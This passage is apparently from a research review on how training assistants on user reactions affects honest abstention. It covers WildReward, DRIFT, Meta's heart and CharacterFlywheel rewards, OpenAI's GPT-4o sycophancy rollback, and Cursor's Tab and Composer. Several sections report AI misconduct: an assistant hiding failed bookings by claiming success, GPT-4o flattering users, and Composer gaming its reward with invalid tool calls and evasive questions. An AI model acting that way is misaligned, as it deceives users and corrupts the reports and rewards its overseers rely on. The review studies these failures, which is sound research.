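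The best evidence on honest abstention comes from Pasch's technical refusals and the assistant's stated limitations in the student data, though both categories include other kinds of response. The votes in Pasch's data suggest a clear penalty for technical refusals, though a smaller one than for safety refusals. The student data are too weak to settle whether people use an assistant less because it admits its limits. The only evidence on hedging is the modest penalty for technical disclaimers.

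None of these studies compares an honest "I don't know" with a wrong answer to the same question. The Chatbot Arena votes contain such pairs, so researchers could make the comparison by counting how many of the answers that beat technical refusals were false.

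## Experiments that train models on user feedback

To test whether training on users' reactions to honest uncertainty makes an assistant express it less, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations and change only the labels on honestly uncertain replies. The closest experiment so far was on safety refusals, and it tested a reward model, not an assistant. Most other researchers have asked whether user feedback makes assistants better overall, and their main results don't show how often the trained assistant says "I don't know."

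### A reward model that turned against refusals

Peng and colleagues built a reward model called WildReward from English and Chinese conversations in WildChat. They had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each user's follow-up message and assign it to one of five levels:

- Explicit rejection, as in "You didn't answer my question."
- Error correction, as in "This code doesn't run."
- Neutral ambiguity, where the message shows no clear attitude.
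- Positive engagement, where the user builds on the response with interest or approval.
- Explicit satisfaction, as in "Thanks, this solves it."

The researchers first classified 10,000 follow-ups with a simpler scheme and found that about 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. To get more positive examples, they took about 12,000 neutral messages that closely resembled a positive message within two turns and relabelled them as positive. They then dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 labelled responses.

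The reward model learns the order of the four remaining levels, numbered from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Given a response and the conversation before it, together called $x$, it estimates the probability that the user's reaction $y$ will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{I}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

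where $\mathbb{I}(y>k)$ is 1 if the reaction was above level $k$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. The response's score is the level the model expects on average:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x)$$

For example, if the three probabilities are 40, 10 and 2 percent, the score is 1.52. The formula depends only on how users are likely to react, so an error that users don't notice doesn't lower the score.

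The order of the levels could also discourage honest abstention. A user might respond to "I don't know" with "You didn't answer my question", which belongs to the lowest level. If the user instead points out a specific error in a confident answer, that feedback belongs one level higher. An assistant could therefore score better for a mistake the user noticed than for admitting ignorance, unless the user only says "This is wrong", which also belongs to the lowest level.

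Because some of the complaints were about proper refusals of harmful requests, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b review the negative labels and correct the ones where the refusal was justified. This changed about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the data. They then retrained the smaller version of the reward model, which has 4 billion parameters, without the correction. They tested both versions on pairs of responses from a public benchmark, where the reward model should give the better response a higher score:

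| Training data | Harmful requests: preferred the refusal | Harmless requests: preferred the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model scored the improper response above the proper refusal for 71.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. It scored answers above refusals almost regardless of what the user had asked, which also explains why it did better on harmless requests.

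The correction had a drawback, since the full model preferred the wrong response for 28 percent of harmless requests. The exact figures may also be unstable. Dropping the relabelled neutral messages, most of which presumably had nothing to do with refusals, lowered the score on harmful requests by 22 points, and Peng and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. But a fall of 62 points is hard to attribute to chance.

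Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than one point when the researchers removed the correction, so a company that tested only those abilities would have seen almost nothing wrong.

This is strong evidence that user complaints can lead a reward model to give a kind of response lower scores, even when the complaints make up a tiny part of the data. But the researchers tested this only for safety refusals, not for honest abstentions or hedged answers. They also didn't train an assistant with the uncorrected reward model to see whether the assistant would stop refusing.

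### Why the correction misses honest abstentions

The first step in the instructions for correcting labels is to check whether the assistant declined, for example with the words "I am unable to." The next step is to check whether the request was harmful. Under these instructions, a refusal is justified if the request was harmful and a mistake if it was harmless. The examples of harmless requests include general knowledge.

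The procedure has no category for harmless questions that the assistant can't answer, so an honest "I'm unable to say who designed the bandstand" would count as a mistaken refusal and keep its negative label.

Adding one would be difficult because judging an abstention requires knowing whether the assistant could have given a correct answer, and the conversation often doesn't show that. A safety refusal is easier to judge because the labeller mostly needs to read the request.

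Other steps might affect abstentions by accident. Peng and colleagues removed responses shorter than ten words, which would exclude a bare "Sorry, I don't know who designed it" but keep a longer abstention that also recommends the county archive. The corrected safety refusals may also make the reward model penalize all non-answers less, which could protect some honest abstentions. The fall from 97 to 72 percent on harmless requests suggests such an effect.

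When a follow-up is ambiguous, the labeller may also judge the response itself and give it the lowest level if it is wrong or misleading. This could catch some mistakes that users miss and so raise the effective detection rate. How much this helps depends on how accurate gpt-oss-120b is on the topic. It might detect a wrong date for a famous battle but probably not an invented architect in a small town.

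Some results suggest that user reactions carry information about truth. On a test of whether reward models choose factual responses over ones with a more appealing style, the larger version of WildReward scored 69.7 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of the eight other reward models. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. But these tests compare right answers with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the reward model would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

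The researchers also report that the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that when it gives one response an 80 percent chance of being better than another, it is right about 80 percent of the time. An assistant trained with it could still sound more certain than its accuracy justifies.

One experiment trained a single assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It generated eight responses to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The assistant's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The mathematics and knowledge tests give no credit for abstaining, so the assistant could have become both more accurate and less willing to admit ignorance.

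### Whether user feedback helps at all

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of using follow-up messages from WildChat and LMSYS to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, and got mixed results. There would be less reason to worry about how training on user reactions affects honesty if it hardly changed assistants.

The most direct way made responses more probable if users had reacted well to them and less probable if users had complained. The other methods used GPT-4o-mini to write new responses, which the models then learned to imitate. In one version it answered random requests. In another it answered requests whose original responses had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder tasks from WildBench. These are the results of training on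 WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| User reactions alone | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

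Much of the improvement seems to come from imitating a stronger model, since training on new answers to random requests worked well without any user feedback. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

Training on user reactions alone helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna. When Vicuna was trained on LMSYS data instead, its MT-Bench score didn't change and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

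A small average effect on overall scores like the ones Liu and colleagues used could easily hide a change in whether an assistant honestly abstains on the few questions it can't answer. In the WildReward experiment, removing 572 corrected labels barely changed the results on chat, mathematics and code, but it reversed the reward model's preference about refusals.

### The argument that evaluators miss the benefit

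Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They asked a model to improve a faulty response, with or without showing it the user's complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions and chose the better one.

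The experiment used 1,000 real complaints, with Gemini 3 Flash as the stronger model and Qwen3-8B as the weaker one. The last row covers only the cases where the complaint determined whether the problem was fixed.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed the problem after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Evaluator preferred the revision that fixed it | 34% | 54% |

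So the complaints helped, but the evaluator often failed to pick the better response, sometimes rating the two as tied. If this also happens when researchers compare trained models, Liu and colleagues may have underestimated the value of user feedback.

The evidence is stronger for using feedback to revise a response than for training on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model, though they expect the result to carry over to training. A model revising a response can use the user's complaint, but a trained assistant has to respond better before the next user complains. The check on real complaints was also unreliable. On 63 examples, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

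They also tested 2,000 responses in which they had planted an error, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. Agreement with the human annotator was much higher on these responses, at 0.81. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for the stronger model and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the weaker one. In a smaller test, even complaining only that something was wrong helped, by 3.4 points for the stronger model and 10.3 points for the weaker one.

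But the researchers started from a correct version each time they planted an error. When an assistant honestly says it doesn't know something, there may be no error to fix. If the user replies, "Just give me the architect's name," an invented name would satisfy the complaint. It could also pass the check on real complaints, which mostly measures whether the revision addressed the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing a real complaint doesn't guarantee a better answer.

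As the evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the corrected response 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix the same error without help, but only 72.2 percent of the time when it needed the complaint to fix it. This is a concern for companies that use language models to catch what users miss, because an evaluator that tends to overlook the mistakes it would make itself gives the least protection on obscure questions, where honest abstention matters most.

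### Training on complaints

Wang, Li and colleagues (*DRIFT*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) got clearer gains by concentrating on dissatisfaction. They used satisfaction labels that GPT-4 had helped create for 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which about 12 percent contained dissatisfaction and 5 percent satisfaction.

They build each training pair from a response that a user disliked and a new, preferred response from the model being trained. The model generates the new response from the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. The researchers then apply direct preference optimisation and generate new preferred responses for the next round.

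On WildBench, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. The length-adjusted win rate rose by only 3 points, which suggests that longer responses account for part of the gain. A rival method that used liked responses as the preferred half of each pair cut the win rate to 20.6 percent after two rounds.

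The results show that complaints can be useful training data, contrary to the more pessimistic reading of Liu and colleagues. What the method does to honest abstention depends on what users complained about:

- If a user complained about "I don't know" and the model then produces a name, training favours the name over the abstention.
- If a user caught an invented name and the model then admits that it doesn't know, training favours the abstention.
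- If the model replaces one invented name with another, training favours the second invention over the first.

Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1 percent of WildChat responses, so most rejected responses in these pairs are probably answers. That might limit the direct harm to the model's willingness to abstain. But the method doesn't check whether the preferred response is true, and an instruction to improve could easily prompt the model to invent an answer instead of admitting it has none. The main results don't include measures of abstention, hedging or calibration, so the net effect is unknown.

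### When users can't see the failure

Complaints are useful partly because the user has noticed something wrong. Training on users' reactions can go badly when users can't see the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen models carry out tasks for simulated users each day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the outcome.

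One group of models handled customer service requests by changing bookings and orders in a database that the customers couldn't see. The customers often thanked the assistant after it had failed. The judge classified the thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted for training were failures.

After 30 days, the success rate on test tasks had fallen from 23 to 4 percent for copies of the larger model trained on user reactions, and from 23 to 13 percent for copies trained on the true outcomes. The experiment had only three training runs of each kind and no untrained copies for comparison, so user reactions may not explain the whole decline. The contrast was clearest on airline tasks, which the models had practised. The success rate on these tasks fell from 25 to 2 percent with training on reactions, but rose from 28 to 35 percent with training on true outcomes.

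When the detection rate is low, unnoticed failures can become examples for the trained model to imitate, as happened here. But Kongsilp measured completed tasks, not abstentions or hedges, so an assistant trained this way might perform worse without becoming more confident.

In a second setting, a simulated shop, the results depended heavily on whether the judge read politeness correctly. Users knew whether they had got the right product, but some were polite even when they hadn't. One version of the judge treated "thank you so much for trying" as full approval. Three of the five training runs with this judge collapsed after the model learned from one to three failures scored this way on the first night.

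A later version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it misread 1.0 percent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8 percent. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with this version stayed close to the models trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had lost most of that gain.

The stricter judge, which stops the assistant from learning from failures, might also stop it from learning that users accepted an honest abstention. If the assistant says "I don't know" and the user replies, "Thanks anyway, I'll ask the archive," the older version might accept the assistant's answer as a good example, while the newer one would probably label the reaction unclear and ignore it.

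In an older study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated user ratings, which are explicit feedback. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to hide the failure by saying that the booking had succeeded, talking the user out of the trip or carrying on as if nothing had happened.

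The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but still learned to steer users away from making them. Reporting a failed booking is different from abstaining or hedging. The researchers also chose a situation where they expected deception to be rewarded, so their result shows what training can do if users punish honesty but can't show how often real users do.

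### Other causes of overconfidence

These experiments make it plausible that training on user reactions could make assistants less likely to admit when they don't know an answer. But an assistant that never says "I don't know" could have learned to guess from something other than user reactions.

Feedback can also come from paid annotators instead of users. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined models at different stages of training, along with reward models and the human judgements used to build them. It identified training on human feedback as a major source of overconfidence and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. The models studied included GPT-4 and Llama 2. When the models expressed confidence, 47 percent of their answers were wrong.

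Other researchers have treated the reward model as part of the problem. In a review of earlier work, Mohamadi and colleagues cite *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, in which Leng and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by calibrating the reward model. A company could therefore train an assistant to avoid hedging through the reward model, without using any chat logs.

Right-or-wrong scoring is another possible source, because many recent models are trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar problems, with no credit for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies in which such training made models worse at abstaining.

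The researchers' own test of eleven leading models, published in November 2025, shows how strong the habit was. They warned the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and also ran a version with no stated penalty.

None of the models abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions under any of the five conditions. They gave about 70,000 responses, and between 6 and 36 percent of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a model that got 6 percent wrong would lose about five points per question on average, whereas abstaining every time would score zero. The models also almost never abstained on school mathematics.

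There were exceptions on a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9 percent of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8 percent with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. Some models could therefore adjust to the penalty, at least when the questions were hard enough.

A model can express uncertainty and still guess. In one response to a mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, that a mistake would lose five points and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but it then gave an incorrect number.

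The test can't identify what caused this behaviour, because the researchers didn't vary how the models had been trained. A company that had never trained on user behaviour could have produced the same results, so an overconfident assistant isn't evidence that training on chat logs in particular is to blame. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can be more cautious. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of OpenAI's factual questions.

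### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of users' reactions to honest abstentions. An experiment that did would start with several copies of one model and train them on the same conversations, changing only some of the labels:

| Copy | Labels on abstentions | Labels on other responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Users' reactions | Users' reactions |
| B | None | Users' reactions |
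| C | Whether abstaining was justified | Users' reactions |
| D | Paid annotators' judgements | Paid annotators' judgements |

If copy A abstained less than copy B, users' reactions to abstentions would be the likely cause. If B abstained less than the original model, rewarding popular answers would discourage abstention even without penalising it. Copy C would show whether better labels could prevent the loss of abstention. Comparing A with D would show whether users push assistants towards guessing more than paid annotators do. Hedged answers would need a similar but separate experiment, since users may accept a hedge where they would reject an abstention.

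Researchers could label the abstentions for copy C by having the original model attempt questions with known answers many times each. They would label an abstention justified if the original model usually got the question wrong. They could then test all the copies on three kinds of new questions: those the original model usually got right, those it usually got wrong and those nobody can answer.

This division matters because the assistant has improved if it stops saying "I don't know" only on questions it can answer correctly. Fewer abstentions on the other two kinds of question, together with more wrong answers, would be worrying. The researchers would have to count safety refusals separately and repeat each training run several times, since a few hundred labels can make a large difference.

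A smaller first step would use the public data behind WildReward. Researchers could find the honest abstentions in it, restore those the ten-word minimum removed, and train the reward model with and without their negative labels. They could then check whether each version scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one. There may be only a few hundred suitable examples, but 572 were enough to reverse the result for safety refusals.

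That would test the reward model on old conversations, but not the full cycle in which an updated assistant draws new reactions and learns from them. Companies that train on feedback from live users, as Meta and OpenAI have done, are best placed to test the cycle. They would need to randomly assign users to differently trained assistants over several rounds of training, and check a sample of answers for mistakes that users never reported.

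## What companies report from training on live users

Companies with live products can test a newly trained assistant by giving it to some users and leaving the rest on the old version. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have all described training on users' reactions. They were assessing their own products with measures they chose, and none reports how often its assistant honestly abstained or hedged before and after training. Their accounts do show how several reward systems treated an assistant that held back, which helps explain why some of these systems made models more cautious and others probably didn't.

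### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users who hearted a 10 percentage point larger share of responses on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up reactions, the odds were 5 percent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

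The researchers trained three versions of the same model. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
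| Change in heart reactions from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100.

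The reward model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised valid safety refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the training examples responsible, but this helped only slightly, whereas relabelling justified refusals worked much better in the WildReward experiment. Han and colleagues relied instead on the separate safety reward, which seems to have prevented most of the harm. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point, and tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise them further.

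Training did less to protect responses that honestly declined to answer. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart reward scored responses to prompts from real users. If someone's question about a bandstand was among the heart reward's prompts, the safety reward never scored the response.

The heart reward also could not penalise a mistake more than an ignored response. Users sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, so an answer naming an invented architect could get one. If the user noticed the error, the answer would get no heart, but "I don't know" would probably get none either. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones and thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

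They didn't test whether the chatbot guessed more often. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the effect on factual questions may have been small. The clearest change was that the chatbot became more cheerful and tried to end conversations. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Training had taught it to use a phrase associated with hearts, and could also teach a model to avoid a phrase that rarely gets them, such as "I don't know".

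The heart model could also affect honesty without being used in training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on factuality and safety. An update that abstained more often might fail the heart check even if nobody had trained it on hearts.

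### Continued conversations with Meta's AI characters

Hearts are explicit feedback, but Meta has also trained on implicit feedback, in the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. In week-long tests on live users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The characters are meant to be entertaining, so the results may not apply to an assistant that answers factual questions.

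The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It ended up using only the predictions for continued conversation and thumbs-up, as extra scores when choosing which generated responses to train the next version to imitate. Nie and colleagues mention that users regenerate responses, but they don't list regeneration among the five signals.

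Using continued conversation as a training signal is much like the rule for BlenderBot that counted any reply as a success, so it would also reward an abstention if the user then rephrased the question.

The thumbs-up signal had a different bias. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question early in a conversation but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions. This is only indirect evidence about abstention and hedging, because a clarifying question expresses uncertainty about what the user wants, not about the facts. But an assistant that says "I don't know" and suggests a better question could also go without a thumbs-up, because the user may give it to the later answer instead.

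Nie and colleagues found other problems. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night, and the models put too much weight on the mood of earlier messages. They decided that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

One failed release also contributed to that decision. For version 12, a reward model rated the new responses above the old ones in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward.

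False refusals on user conversations fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent across the 15 versions. It's impossible to tell how much user reactions contributed, because annotators also marked false refusals throughout development. The measure counts responses that incorrectly refuse to give a normal answer and has no separate category for honest abstention, so some of the fall may come from characters no longer admitting when they didn't know something.

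### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

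OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as one of the ways the company already taught its models how to behave, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode involved explicit feedback, and OpenAI reported nothing about hedging, abstentions or refusals. It is relevant because a similar shift in the balance of rewards could affect honesty. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, and a simple calculation shows how that can happen.

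Suppose the main reward scores an honest abstention half a point above a guess, while each of two new rewards scores the guess one point above the abstention. If a developer adds one new reward at 20 percent weight and keeps the main one at 80 percent, the abstention still scores higher, by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If the developer adds both at 20 percent, the main reward's weight falls to 60 percent and the guess scores higher by 0.1 points. Testing each new reward separately would not have revealed this reversal.

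OpenAI also explained why its checks didn't stop the release. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

At the time, OpenAI used hallucination tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. It could therefore have released an update that guessed more often if users liked it. After the episode, the company promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when users respond well in tests.

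### A reward for showing nothing

Cursor had the opposite problem with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and for some of them nobody could predict what the programmer will do next. Bad suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, explain the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

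$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. More generally, if acceptance earns $a$, rejection costs $b$ and silence earns $s$, showing the suggestion is better when

$$p > \frac{s+b}{a+b}$$

A developer who wanted a 50 percent threshold could set the rewards to 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Cursor's rule is equivalent to an exam that gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts a third of a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. The reward used in the product also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

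Companies can also reduce bad suggestions by filtering the model's output instead of training the model further. Jackson and colleagues cite an outside analysis from 2022 of GitHub Copilot, a similar tool. Copilot scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor preferred to train the model because it already had a detailed representation of the code.

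The new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions would have hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all of the net reduction would then have been in rejected suggestions. Cursor doesn't give the acceptance rate itself or any margin of error.

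Tab is the best example in this section of user behaviour training a model to withhold suggestions when its confidence is low. But showing nothing differs from refusing or hedging, because it doesn't reveal the model's uncertainty to the user. The programmer keeps typing and may never know that the model had nothing to offer, whereas someone who asks a chat assistant a question will notice an answer of "I don't know" and may react badly.

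An accepted suggestion may also be wrong. Suppose programmers accept every correct suggestion and every wrong one whose error they miss. If they catch 75 percent or fewer of the wrong suggestions, even a suggestion certain to be wrong has at least a 25 percent chance of being accepted. If they catch 90 percent, the model should show any suggestion with more than about a 17 percent chance of being correct. Programmers can find more mistakes by running the code, but only after accepting the suggestion.

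### An agent that avoided editing

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and can release a new version about every five hours. Each version must pass a set of tests before release.

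In a comparison on live users, edits by the trained version were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Researchers look for this kind of implicit feedback in chat logs, but Cursor doesn't explain how it identifies these messages or how much they contribute to the reward.

The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any training example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

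This result suggests that leaving honest abstentions out of the training data to protect them could still change how often the model abstains. When reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less likely, it has to make other responses more likely, and these can include abstentions that are never penalised, even if they are never rewarded. Abstentions would therefore become more common if the remaining answers were mostly penalised, and less common if those answers were mostly rewarded.

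The second way involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wouldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. It hasn't published either version, so outsiders can't check what caused the problem.

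A question can be a good response to an unclear request, but Composer was also using questions to avoid work that might go wrong. Its shift towards asking therefore doesn't show that it became more honest. Similarly, if a chat assistant could escape every penalty by saying "I don't know", it might learn to say so about questions it could answer. A log might not show the difference, because an honest abstention and an evasive one can have the same wording.

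### Which features of the reward decide the direction

Cursor's two models moved towards holding back, while the heart reward and the thumbs-up model at Meta were biased against it. All four used reactions from live users, so that alone can't explain the difference. The score a model gets for holding back also matters, as does whether an attempt can score lower than that.

| System | What a failed attempt gets | What holding back gets | Likely direction |
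|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's heart reward | No heart | Usually no heart | Towards attempting an answer |
| Meta's thumbs-up model | No thumbs-up | Often none, even if it leads to a good answer | Towards attempting an answer |
| Cursor Tab | A penalty, if the user rejects it | Zero, set by the company | Towards silence below a chosen threshold |
| Composer before the change | A penalty | No penalty for unwritten code | Towards asking questions |

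In the Meta systems, a failed attempt and a cautious response could both receive zero reward, so trying carried little risk of a lower reward. Cursor gave bad attempts negative rewards, so holding back scored better when failure was likely.

The timing of the reaction also matters. Clarifying questions scored too low in Meta's thumbs-up model and too high in Composer, though they serve a similar purpose in both products. At Meta, users gave their approval to the later answer that the question had made possible. In Composer, bad edits were penalized, so the model could avoid the penalty by asking a question instead. A reward based on the whole conversation would give the question a share of either result, but would make it harder to tell which message caused the success or failure.

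The score Cursor assigns to silence works partly because Tab makes suggestions without being asked. To use the same rule in a chat assistant, a company would have to decide how to score an abstention when the user has asked for an answer. It would also need the rejection rate to reflect real mistakes, and users can probably spot those less well in a factual answer than in a code suggestion.

None of the four systems in the table scored hedged answers separately. In chat, the reward would depend on the user's reaction to the whole response, so a hedge would increase the reward only if it improved that reaction.

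### What companies leave out

Companies can collect far more implicit feedback than ratings. Chai Research reports that users of its chatbots regenerated around 20 percent of responses, or 14 million a day, while they edited 3 percent and rated 1 percent.

Large assistant makers have disclosed little about whether they use implicit signals such as reformulation, regeneration or abandonment. A rare exception is the Qwen Team's work on coding logs, which counts a restated requirement as a rejection. No maker of a general question-answering assistant appears to have published how training on these signals affected honest abstention or hedging in its product.

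OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer each response and how often the answers are correct. Switching models is implicit feedback, similar to regenerating a response, since the user may be looking for a better answer.

This training changes which model answers a question but leaves the models themselves unchanged. It could still affect how often users see an honest "I don't know". If users switch models after that reply, the router might learn to send similar questions to a more capable model, which would help if that model could answer them correctly. The router might also learn to favor a model that guesses, although the correctness measure should discourage this where OpenAI can check the answer.

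A later release shows how hard it is to tell from a company's announcement what effect user feedback had. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes an update that gives fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats, and says the update directly reflects user feedback on tone, relevance and flow. In its main example, which is about safety, a user asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow. The previous model began with a long explanation of what it couldn't do, while the new one began helping immediately. The announcement doesn't say whether user feedback was used as a reward in training or only led employees to change something.

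The updated model also made fewer factual errors. On questions in fields such as medicine and law, hallucinations fell by 26.8 percent when the model could search the web and by 19.7 percent when it couldn't. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, they fell by 22.5 percent with search and 9.6 percent without it. A model can therefore use fewer caveats without making more mistakes, at least when it is also improving in other ways.

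But the flagged conversations include only errors that somebody noticed. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the model abstained, although it did report this for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from more correct answers and how much from abstaining more often.

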